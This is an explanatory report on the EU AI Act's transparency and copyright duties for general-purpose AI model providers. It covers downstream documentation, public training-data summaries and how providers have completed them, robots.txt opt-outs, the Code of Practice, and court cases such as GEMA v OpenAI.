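| Manage risks (Article 9) | Known risks, measures against them, scope of testing | Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Risks, countermeasures and tests |
| Govern data (Article 10) | Data quality, gaps, bias checks and their results | Type, origin and curation of data | Gaps, bias checks and results |
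| Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance, how it varies, causes of failure, vulnerabilities | Formats and size limits of inputs and outputs | Any measure of performance or security |
| Keep records (Article 12) | Whether the developer logs the model's operation, and access to relevant logs | How the model interacts with other software | Information about logs |
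| Monitor the product and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Prompt notice of new flaws, updates and incidents in other products | Documentation that the developer keeps up to date | Prompt warnings |

Annex XII therefore helps the firm connect the model to its product, but contains little about how well the model works. Yet the firm's own technical documentation must state how accurate the tool is for the specific groups of people on whom employers will use it.

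Suppose the tool gives lower scores to applicants who write in a second language. The firm could discover this by submitting pairs of CVs that describe the same career in different styles, for example. Schnurr accepts that a firm can, in principle, test its finished system's performance independently, but argues that information from suppliers makes it easier to find the causes of poor performance. Here, the firm would learn from the Annex XII information that the developer had collected text from the web and filtered it, but not necessarily whether the filter had removed much of the text by second-language writers. The firm would also need the developer's account of how it dealt with bias, but that would be in the authorities' part of the form, which the firm could not read.

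If the developer has signed the Code, the firm can ask for this account and should normally get an answer within 14 days. The firm would have to show that it needs the information, and the developer could still object that answering would reveal a trade secret.

The firm can also rely on its contract. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* page shows that the Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to this paragraph, so it now expressly covers companies that supply models. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, which could help a small firm negotiate with a large developer.

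A contract does not help a firm that has no direct dealings with the developer. Many firms access a model through a cloud company or buy a product that already contains one. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. A company that builds on such a product may have no contract with the model's developer, and the product's provider may not have full information about the model. Schnurr recommends that each supplier collect the information it needs from its own suppliers and pass it along the chain. Article 25(4) largely does not address the earlier links in that chain.

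Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, so that they do not take on duties for products they never expected. This would protect a small supplier from the costs of those duties, but the recruitment firm might then have to find another model.

The Act is more specific when a company builds on a finished AI system. If the firm turned a general-purpose chatbot into a recruitment tool, the chatbot's provider would have to tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The Digital Omnibus spelled out these requirements in Article 25(2). The Commission could fill much of the gap in the recruitment example by adding similar items to Annex XII through a delegated act.

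However, more disclosure could reveal performance data that suppliers may regard as commercially sensitive and vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it on behalf of the downstream firm. Article 25(4) does not currently provide its own legal basis for either arrangement.

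### How good is the documentation?

The authorities' files are confidential, and developers may share downstream information only with customers, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well providers perform either duty, though they can judge what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are roughly the same as general-purpose AI models. Each developer could earn one point for each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

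The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then submit corrections or new disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, earning 15 percent of the available points on average, and did little better on compute, at 26 percent.

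The Act now requires AI companies to give downstream providers or the authorities some of the information they withheld from the public. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Mistral, did not publish a full set of basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Annex XII lists both among the information for downstream providers. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute and energy they used for the final training run, which providers must document for the authorities.

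Published test results were more common but hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies reported evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, so the recruitment firm could not safely rely on these scores. Only four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

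The Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. It fell partly because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, the researchers made several others stricter, and half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest overall scores.

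These results do not show whether companies are complying with the Act. The researchers assessed flagship models as of May 2025, before the duties began, and providers have until August 2027 to document models already on the EU market. Signatories of the Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than other companies, but Wan and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the Code, which was published midway through their work. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's Transparency chapter.

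The Index suggests that business customers can influence how much companies disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into a product. The sample is small, though, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

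There is less evidence from downstream firms themselves. Schnurr reports that they are already asking suppliers for clarity about their high-risk obligations, and that delays to technical standards have made the problem worse. The paper does not include a survey, and CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input. Schnurr also writes that a developer with many customers could receive large numbers of broad or speculative questions, and that answering them could delay its replies to firms with a real need.

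A firm that does not get the required information can now complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page asks for a reasoned complaint with enough information to assess the alleged breach. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones through this channel, which may deter a firm whose product depends on the developer.

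## What must providers publish about training data, and do they?

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to publish a summary of its model's training data. If a photographer suspects that an image generator was trained on her pictures, this summary is the only document she is entitled to read. She has no contract with the developer and no right to see the technical file.

Recital 107 says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. It suggests that a provider could list its main data collections and describe the rest in words. But the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the AI Office must take account of trade secrets.

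The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) provides a form for the summary described in the recital. The Commission drafted it after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, then took comments from 111 stakeholders. The notice describes several uses of the summary besides copyright. People could find out whether a company trains on data it collects from its users, downstream providers could judge how diverse the training data is, and researchers could study a model's likely limitations. Companies could also find out whether a developer trained its model on the output of their own models.

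### The template

The form has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and describes the training data as a whole: the types of content, the languages, the latest date of collection and the approximate size. For size, it only has to tick one of three bands. For text, the boundaries between bands are 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, so the top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. For images, they are 1 million and 1 billion images, and for audio and video, 10,000 and 1 million hours.

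The top size band for text training data no longer separates large models from small ones. *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* (Maynard) compared the summaries available in mid-2026 and found that this band included both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters.

In the second part, the provider describes its sources. The level of detail depends on the type of source, partly to protect trade secrets.

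| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Content licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | The licensors, the works and the amounts |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not already public |
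| Content it scraped from the web | Names, purpose and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the period, the type of content, and the top domains | Other domains, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used data from its AI models or other products, and which products | The amount |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | The amount |
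| Other sources, such as material it digitised itself | A description in words | Names and amounts |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data the provider used for one type of media, such as images.

In the third part, on data processing, the provider describes how it respected rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, which its copyright policy also covers, and how it tried to keep illegal content out of the training data. It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable.

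The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents the model retrieves only when answering a question. The provider must publish it by the day the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever it publicly distributes the model. A provider that trains the model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

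A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model must name the original model in its summary. Getty Images (2026), for example, names Bria's Fibo Lite as the model behind its image generator and refers readers to Bria's summary.

### The list of web domains

The list of domains (the main part of a web address, such as example.com) is probably the most useful item for rightsholders. The provider ranks the domains it scraped by the amount of content it took from each, and lists the top 10 percent. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If each scraped 2 million domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one would list 1,000.

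The list covers only what the provider scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that a third party compiles. On the form, Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the provider names the collection but not the websites in it. A website's content can therefore be in the training data without the website appearing on the list.

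### What could a photographer or small publisher learn?

Suppose the photographer sells prints on her own website, shows pictures on a large photo-sharing platform and licenses others through an agency. She could learn from a properly completed form roughly how many images the model trained on, which large public image datasets the developer used, which crawlers it ran and when, and how it treated websites that had opted out. She could follow the links to the public datasets and search them for her pictures. If the developer had scraped a lot of content from the photo-sharing platform, the form would include the platform's domain.

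She could not learn whether the developer used a particular photograph. Her own website would probably be too small to be in the top 10 percent, and she could not tell from the platform's name which of its pictures the developer collected. If the agency had licensed its archive, the form would show only that the developer had some licences for images.

Her pictures could also have reached the developer through a data broker. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary* confirms that the company obtained private image datasets from third parties. It does not name them because the deals are confidential, and the template allows this omission.

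A small publisher, such as a local newspaper, could use the crawler's name to search its server records for past visits and to block the crawler in future. But those records would not show whether the developer had obtained the newspaper's articles from Common Crawl. To check that, the newspaper would need to know which version of Common Crawl the developer used.

If a domain is not on the list, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped it for training, but providers don't have to answer.

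Completed forms can contain much less than the template requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market and a month after enforcement began. OpenAI selects the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. In the field for domains, it lists categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites" instead of naming any domains.

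OpenAI also states that it used public datasets of all four types of media, but it names only Common Crawl, for text, and does not give the version. Under the 3 percent rule, it could leave out every public image dataset only if it had used at least 34 of them, with none above the threshold. The same is true of audio and video.

Two of OpenAI's other answers are hard to interpret. When asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI adds and ticks a box marked "Other" instead of choosing "Yes" or "No", and explains that its partnerships may include access to archives. It also says that it didn't train on users' interactions with the model but did use data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, through which many people interact with its models.

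A newspaper would at least learn that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot and that the collection period runs from about March 2013 to May 2026. A photographer would learn that the model was trained on more than a billion images, but would learn almost nothing about where they came from.

### How many providers have published a summary?

In the first months after the duty began, the best-known developers published none of the required summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models all came out between August and December 2025. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a commentary from a digital policy think tank, quotes in full what they had published about the training data, which in each case was a short passage naming broad kinds of source, such as public information from the internet.

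The first systematic assessment was *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. They looked for summaries using search engines and AI search tools, and checked model repositories and companies' legal pages by hand. By 12 January 2026 they had found five, including a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that followed the template's structure but did not mention the Act.

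The researchers wrote 242 checks, which they call metrics, to grade the summaries. For example, one is whether the provider gives its name, and another is whether it gives contact details. A summary earns 1, 0.5 or 0 for each check, multiplied by a weight for importance. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency score, while checks on accessibility and comprehension produce a usefulness score, meaning how far readers could act on the information.

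Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9 percent for transparency and 97.1 percent for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3 and 24.5 percent. The other three, from Hugging Face, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI, scored between 82 and 89 percent for transparency and between 71 and 95 percent for usefulness.

These scores measure the quality of the documents. Outsiders cannot see the training data, so they cannot confirm that what a provider writes is true or complete. The scores also do not measure legal compliance, because the researchers counted the template's optional fields as compulsory, so a provider could lose points without breaking any rule. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than two independent scores.

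*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that if small open-source teams can complete the form, well-funded companies certainly can. That is persuasive about cost, but the small teams often had less to disclose. According to Maynard, the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 reported no commercial licences, no crawling of their own and no user data. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about that. A company with scraped pages, user data and confidential deals has more to disclose and more reason to withhold it.

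The number of summaries rose sharply around the start of enforcement. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab reported finding 39 summaries and evaluating 38. It thought 20 more models needed one, not counting those with a 2027 deadline. The lab gave most summaries about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

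The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page later listed 80 summaries. The group had graded 64 and was still evaluating the other 16. It also listed 46 models that needed a summary, according to its preliminary analysis, but for which it could find none. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
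| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |
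| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only ten of the 64 graded summaries earned at least a B+ on both measures, and none came from the largest AI companies. In August the group had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the later list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

Of the 46 models without a summary, 14 are Google's, six are Anthropic's, four are OpenAI's and four are IBM's, although IBM ranked first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. These figures cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and the group may have missed some documents.

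### Common defects

The summaries are hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab found some almost by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documentation. Maynard points out that nobody keeps an official register, and that providers publish in formats ranging from PDF files to an interactive widget. A rightsholder who cannot find a summary cannot tell whether the provider has broken the law or put it somewhere obscure.

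In August, the AI Accountability Lab also reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not state which version, and some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Google covered whole families of models with one document despite significant differences in how it had trained them, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that revealed such differences. Providers also used vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did.

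A training data summary can look complete and still be of little use. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) page, OpenAI's summary for that model follows the template's structure and scores 67.8 percent for transparency, but 47.5 percent for usefulness. The usefulness score is only 24.1 percent for the section on scraped data and 7.7 percent for the section on public datasets, the two sections a photographer or publisher would check first.

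### How do providers explain the gaps?

Models already on the EU market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027. Their providers may leave out information that they cannot recover, or could recover only with disproportionate effort, as long as they state and justify the gaps. Maynard attributes most of the summaries missing in mid-2026 to this deadline, but the deadline cannot explain all of them. Mistral's 3-series models, for instance, reached the market in December 2025, yet Maynard found no Mistral summary using the template.

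The later deadline could also encourage providers to present new models as old ones. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) warned that a provider might describe a new release as an incremental update to a model from before August 2025. Providers could argue this because the Commission's guidelines treat a later version from the original provider as the same model.

Companies have also said they needed time. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements. The template had been public for almost six months by then.

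Open Future suspected that companies were waiting for one another, since the Commission could not yet fine anyone. OpenAI's timing fits this suspicion, as the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's powers began. The AI Office has since begun to investigate missing and inadequate summaries.

### How much detail should the summary contain?

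Leading developers used to disclose more about their training data. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). By the time the Act became law, training data was one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets", in the words of Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024). When the AI Office presented its first proposals for the template, the law firm Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* predicted another "key battleground" between developers and rightsholders.

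Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation had proposed a stricter template, with precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, more information about licensed data, and technical details of how developers filter and anonymise data. The Commission adopted their categories of data sources and their view that the summary should cover all stages of training, but not the level of detail they wanted. Open Future blames industry lobbying for this. It also predicted that companies asked for general descriptions would use stock phrases, such as saying they use appropriate filters. OpenAI comes close to this in its form for GPT-6 Astra, where it writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering and keyword rules.

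Open Future and Mozilla have a more technical objection to the domain list. They wanted a separate weighted list for each type of media, covering the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains. The Commission chose a higher percentage, but requires only that the list be "representative" across types of media "where applicable". A provider could read this as allowing one combined list.

The template also does not define how to compare the size of a photograph with that of an article. If a provider ranked domains by file size, image and video sites would rank highest. With another measure, text sites could displace them, and the photographer might not find even the large photo-sharing platform listed.

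Developers' main argument against more detail is that their choice of data is a trade secret. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, challenging a similar Californian law on this ground. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The European Commission tried to protect such secrets by not requiring the exact mix of sources. It also argues that identifying individual works would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53 requires.

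Open Future doubts that a properly completed form would reveal anything valuable. It believes the major developers all train their core models on more or less the same public data, so their lists of domains would be nearly identical. This is plausible for data from the open web, but nobody can test it until several large developers publish their lists. It is less plausible for licensed, synthetic or specially commissioned data, which probably varies more between companies.

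### Does disclosure achieve its purpose?

Even a perfectly completed form might not help the photographer enforce her rights, because it describes the training data without telling her whether her photographs are in it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares what disclosure laws require with what each of their goals would need. It argues that to protect their copyright, creators need to be able to submit a work and be told whether it is in the training data. The paper calls this membership access, and no current policy requires it.

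Disclosures are also hard to verify. A model can retain a text without ever reproducing it, so a rightsholder who fails to extract her work from a model has not shown that the provider left it out of the training data. Checking would require access to that data. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but under Recital 108 it does not check work by work whether the provider used particular content.

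Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products in a random sample misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The researchers acknowledge that the EU has a clearer route to enforcement than California, where no agency is specifically responsible for enforcing the training-data law.

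Developers also have a reason to withhold information, because full disclosure could give rightsholders evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues conclude that a company might rationally prefer California's penalty for disclosing too little, which is at most $2,500 per violation. The EU's maximum fine is far higher, so disclosure may be the better choice there if the Commission is willing to impose large fines.

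A general description can be more useful to readers who are not trying to prove that a developer used a particular work. Shen and colleagues accept that it can show whether a developer used varied sources or personal data. For example, the firm with the recruitment tool could learn which languages the training data covers. But the firm would need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represents second-language writers fairly. Even that would not show how the tool treats them, because a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training, and balanced data does not guarantee an unbiased model.

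Orr adds that a list of contents does not explain the choices behind it. A crawler must collect some pages before others, and research suggests that the order can favour older, well-linked English-language sites from institutions. The template requires a description of the crawler's behaviour, but its examples cover paywalls, passwords and opt-outs, not how pages are selected.

The Commission has said it will revise the template where necessary. It could introduce finer size bands, require providers to state which version of Common Crawl they used, and ask for a separate list of domains for each type of media. A compulsory service that told the photographer whether a developer had used her pictures would probably require a change to Article 53 itself, because the Commission considers that the summary does not extend to individual works.

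## What must providers do about copyright?

A photographer may be unable to find out whether a developer used her pictures, but she can tell developers not to use them. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a copyright policy under which it identifies and respects such refusals, including with state-of-the-art technology. The right to refuse comes from an older law, Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market.

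### When may a developer copy without permission?

To train a model on a photograph or an article, a developer has to download it, and usually also stores and converts it. Each step makes a copy, and EU law generally gives authors the exclusive right to permit or forbid copies. The 2019 directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends.

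Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, explains who may rely on each exception. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, with lawful access to the work, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right to mine it. For works on the public internet, Article 4(3) gives "machine-readable means" as an example of how to reserve that right.

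A company may copy the pictures on a photographer's website to train a model unless she reserves her rights. If she does, the company needs a licence, but a university that mines the pictures for scientific research does not.

The AI Act suggests that the exception covers training generative AI, because Article 53(1)(c) refers to reservations under Article 4(3), and these would matter little if the exception did not cover training. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, also thinks that the exception generally covers training, according to the court's press release on his opinion in Like Company v Google, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Some rightsholders argue that lawmakers never meant the exception for generative AI, which barely existed in 2019.

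### What counts as a machine-readable reservation?

The directive does not prescribe a format. The most common one is robots.txt, a plain text file that a website's owner places at the site's main address and that a well-behaved crawler reads before it collects anything. To keep out OpenAI's crawler, a local newspaper would write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the second marks every page as off limits to it. The file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. A large study by Kim and colleagues, cited in Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), found that scrapers obey robots.txt selectively.

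Even when crawlers obey it, robots.txt has several weaknesses as a copyright tool:

- The newspaper has to name each crawler it wants to exclude, and new ones keep appearing. It could exclude all crawlers at once, but would then disappear from search engines too.
- The file controls which pages a crawler visits, not what the company does with them. A site can separate the two only if the company offers a way to do so. Google, for example, recognises the name Google-Extended, which a site can use to refuse AI training while staying in Google's search results.
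- The instruction applies to a web address and not to a work. The photographer can edit the file on her own website, but not the one on the photo-sharing platform or on a blog that copied her picture.
- A new instruction does not remove copies that a developer has already made.

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to support a remedy for the first weakness by 2027. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes the proposal of 30 October 2026, which would let a site use a few lines in robots.txt to tell all crawlers not to use it for AI training. An Anthropic employee wrote the proposal, and it has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardised robots.txt. An IETF working group has spent nearly two years on its own drafts. Cooper thinks the new signal could become the standard in practice anyway, but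 notes that it has no equivalent setting for search and does not cover the use of web pages to answer questions after training.

A reservation written in ordinary language, such as a sentence in a website's terms of use, is harder to classify. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid means, and thinks that terms of use could also suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand them. On this view, more reservations will count as machine-readable as software gets better at reading. That would help small publishers with no technical staff, but developers would have to interpret the legal terms of millions of websites and would be liable for mistakes.

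### The Commission's unfinished list of protocols

Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to following robots.txt. They also commit to following other machine-readable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and "generally agreed" through discussions at EU level. The European Commission has tried to organise that agreement but has not yet succeeded.

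The Commission asked for views in early 2026 and planned to finalize a list after two workshops. De Champris (2026) reports in *Copyright & AI* that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission then delayed the second. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard among its main concerns.

Two of the seven candidates have received most of the attention. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), developed by French publishers, lets a website declare that it reserves its mining rights and point to its licensing terms. The other, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), attaches the reservation to the image or other file itself. De Champris, writing on a technology trade association's blog, considers both unworkable. He argues that TDMRep duplicates existing tools, and that the data attached to a file can be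 altered and is routinely stripped out when websites process uploads. He would leave the matter to bodies such as the IETF. He also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops.

The objection to attached data is serious, but a photographer whose work circulates on other people's websites needs a reservation that stays attached to the picture, which robots.txt cannot provide. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, proposes an EU registry of reservations. The photographer could then register once, although developers would still need a way to match the pictures they collect to the entries.

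### The measures in the Code of Practice

The Code's Copyright chapter turns the one-sentence duty in Article 53(1)(c) into five measures.

| Measure | What signatories commit to | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Write the policy in a single document, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it within the company | The Code only encourages them to publish a summary |
| Lawful crawling | Do not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and exclude websites that EU courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial-scale infringers | A pirate site that no court or authority has recognised stays off the exclusion list |
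| Reservations | Use crawlers that follow robots.txt and other qualifying protocols, and give rightsholders information about those crawlers | It covers only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf |
| Infringing outputs | Use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and prohibit infringing uses in the model's terms | There is no numerical limit or required test |
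| Complaints | Name a contact point, accept electronic complaints from rightsholders and handle them diligently within a reasonable time | There is no fixed deadline and no right to compensation |

The limit on the third measure matters because many developers train on ready-made collections such as Common Crawl. The Code's crawling measures do not require a signatory that downloads such a collection to check whether rightsholders have reserved their rights in its contents. Article 53(1)(c) contains no such limit, so a provider that trains on the collection without checking may comply with the Code but not with the Act.

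The Code also encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that a reservation of rights does not harm a website's position in search results. Otherwise, a newspaper might have to choose between protecting its articles and keeping its readers. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, objects that people who use AI answers will get less information than people who use search, and that the distinction between the two will soon be obsolete because companies are merging them.

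### Does the duty apply to training outside the EU?

Recital 106 of the AI Act states that any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. According to Bruegel, hardly any leading model has been trained in the EU, so this affects most of the market.

The recital's stated reason is fair competition. Suppose one developer trains in Paris and leaves out all reserved works, while another trains in Texas and uses everything, and both sell their models in France. If the duty covered only the Paris developer, the Texas developer would have more data at lower cost, and the Paris developer would have a reason to move its training abroad.

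The main objection is that copyright is territorial, meaning that whether copying is lawful depends on the law of the country where it happens. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais's view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a developer could argue that this law does not apply to copies made in Texas, so the policy need not cover them.

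Defenders of the recital can answer that the duty is a condition for selling in the EU and does not extend copyright itself. On this reading, the copying in Texas remains lawful if American law allows it, but the developer may not sell the model in the EU without a policy that respects reservations. The photographer would gain no new copyright claim over that copying, though the Commission could act against the provider. This reading fits the wording of Article 53, which applies to providers because they place models on the EU market. It also prevents the duty from having almost no effect, though a court that applied territoriality strictly could still reject this reading.

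Bruegel objects on practical grounds, arguing that developers will not retrain their models for Europe, so if American courts allow training on protected works, the EU will have to relax its rules or lose access to the best models. American law is less settled than this suggests. Kochetkov compares two rulings from 2025. In Bartz v Anthropic, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence, the court rejected the fair use defence.

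The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the question soon. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats protection against training abroad as one of the hypothetical issues in Like Company v Google and advises the Court to leave those issues aside.

### Two court cases

A provider that respects every reservation can still infringe copyright if its model reproduces works it was trained on. The Munich Regional Court considered this problem in GEMA v OpenAI, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT repeated in response to simple prompts.

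The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorised lyrics were copies, even though they were stored as numerical parameters. It accepted that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse training data. But it held that the exception did not apply to a lasting copy inside the model, because such a copy goes beyond analysis and harms the rightsholder's ability to profit from the work. The court also held that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright and that OpenAI was responsible for them, rather than the users who typed the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

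If higher courts agree, reservations will account for only part of a provider's legal risk. The provider would also have to prevent memorisation, for example by removing duplicate texts from the training data, because a filter that only blocks infringing answers would leave the copy in the model.

*Like Company v Google* mainly concerns what a chatbot retrieves after training. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that runs a free news site about Lake Balaton, claims that Google infringed the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, and the summary included the dimensions of a pool the article never mentioned.

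Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court to reject the two questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally permits training. According to Cornelißen, this holds only if the developer avoids obviously illegal sources, does not break through technical protection and respects reservations.

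On retrieval, Szpunar separates facts, which anyone may repeat, from the way an article expresses them. A chatbot may infringe the publisher's right if it gets past a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer recognisably reuses enough of the article's expression that the reader no longer needs the original. He rejects Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly consent to this use, but thinks the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

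The opinion does not bind the Court, whose judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for judgment. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. He argues that no competition authority has confirmed the central assumption, that publishers can bargain with the companies that use their articles.

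### What the duty does not settle

National courts decide under copyright law whether a particular act of training was lawful, so a provider with an excellent copyright policy under Article 53(1)(c) can still lose in court. The article also gives authors no right to payment or to be named. Kochetkov examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents, mainly from the EU and the United States, and found none that creates a general duty to credit authors for the use of their works in training.

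If the photographer reserves her rights in 2026, a developer's crawler must avoid her website from then on, but neither the Act nor the Code states whether the developer may train its next model on copies made in 2023.
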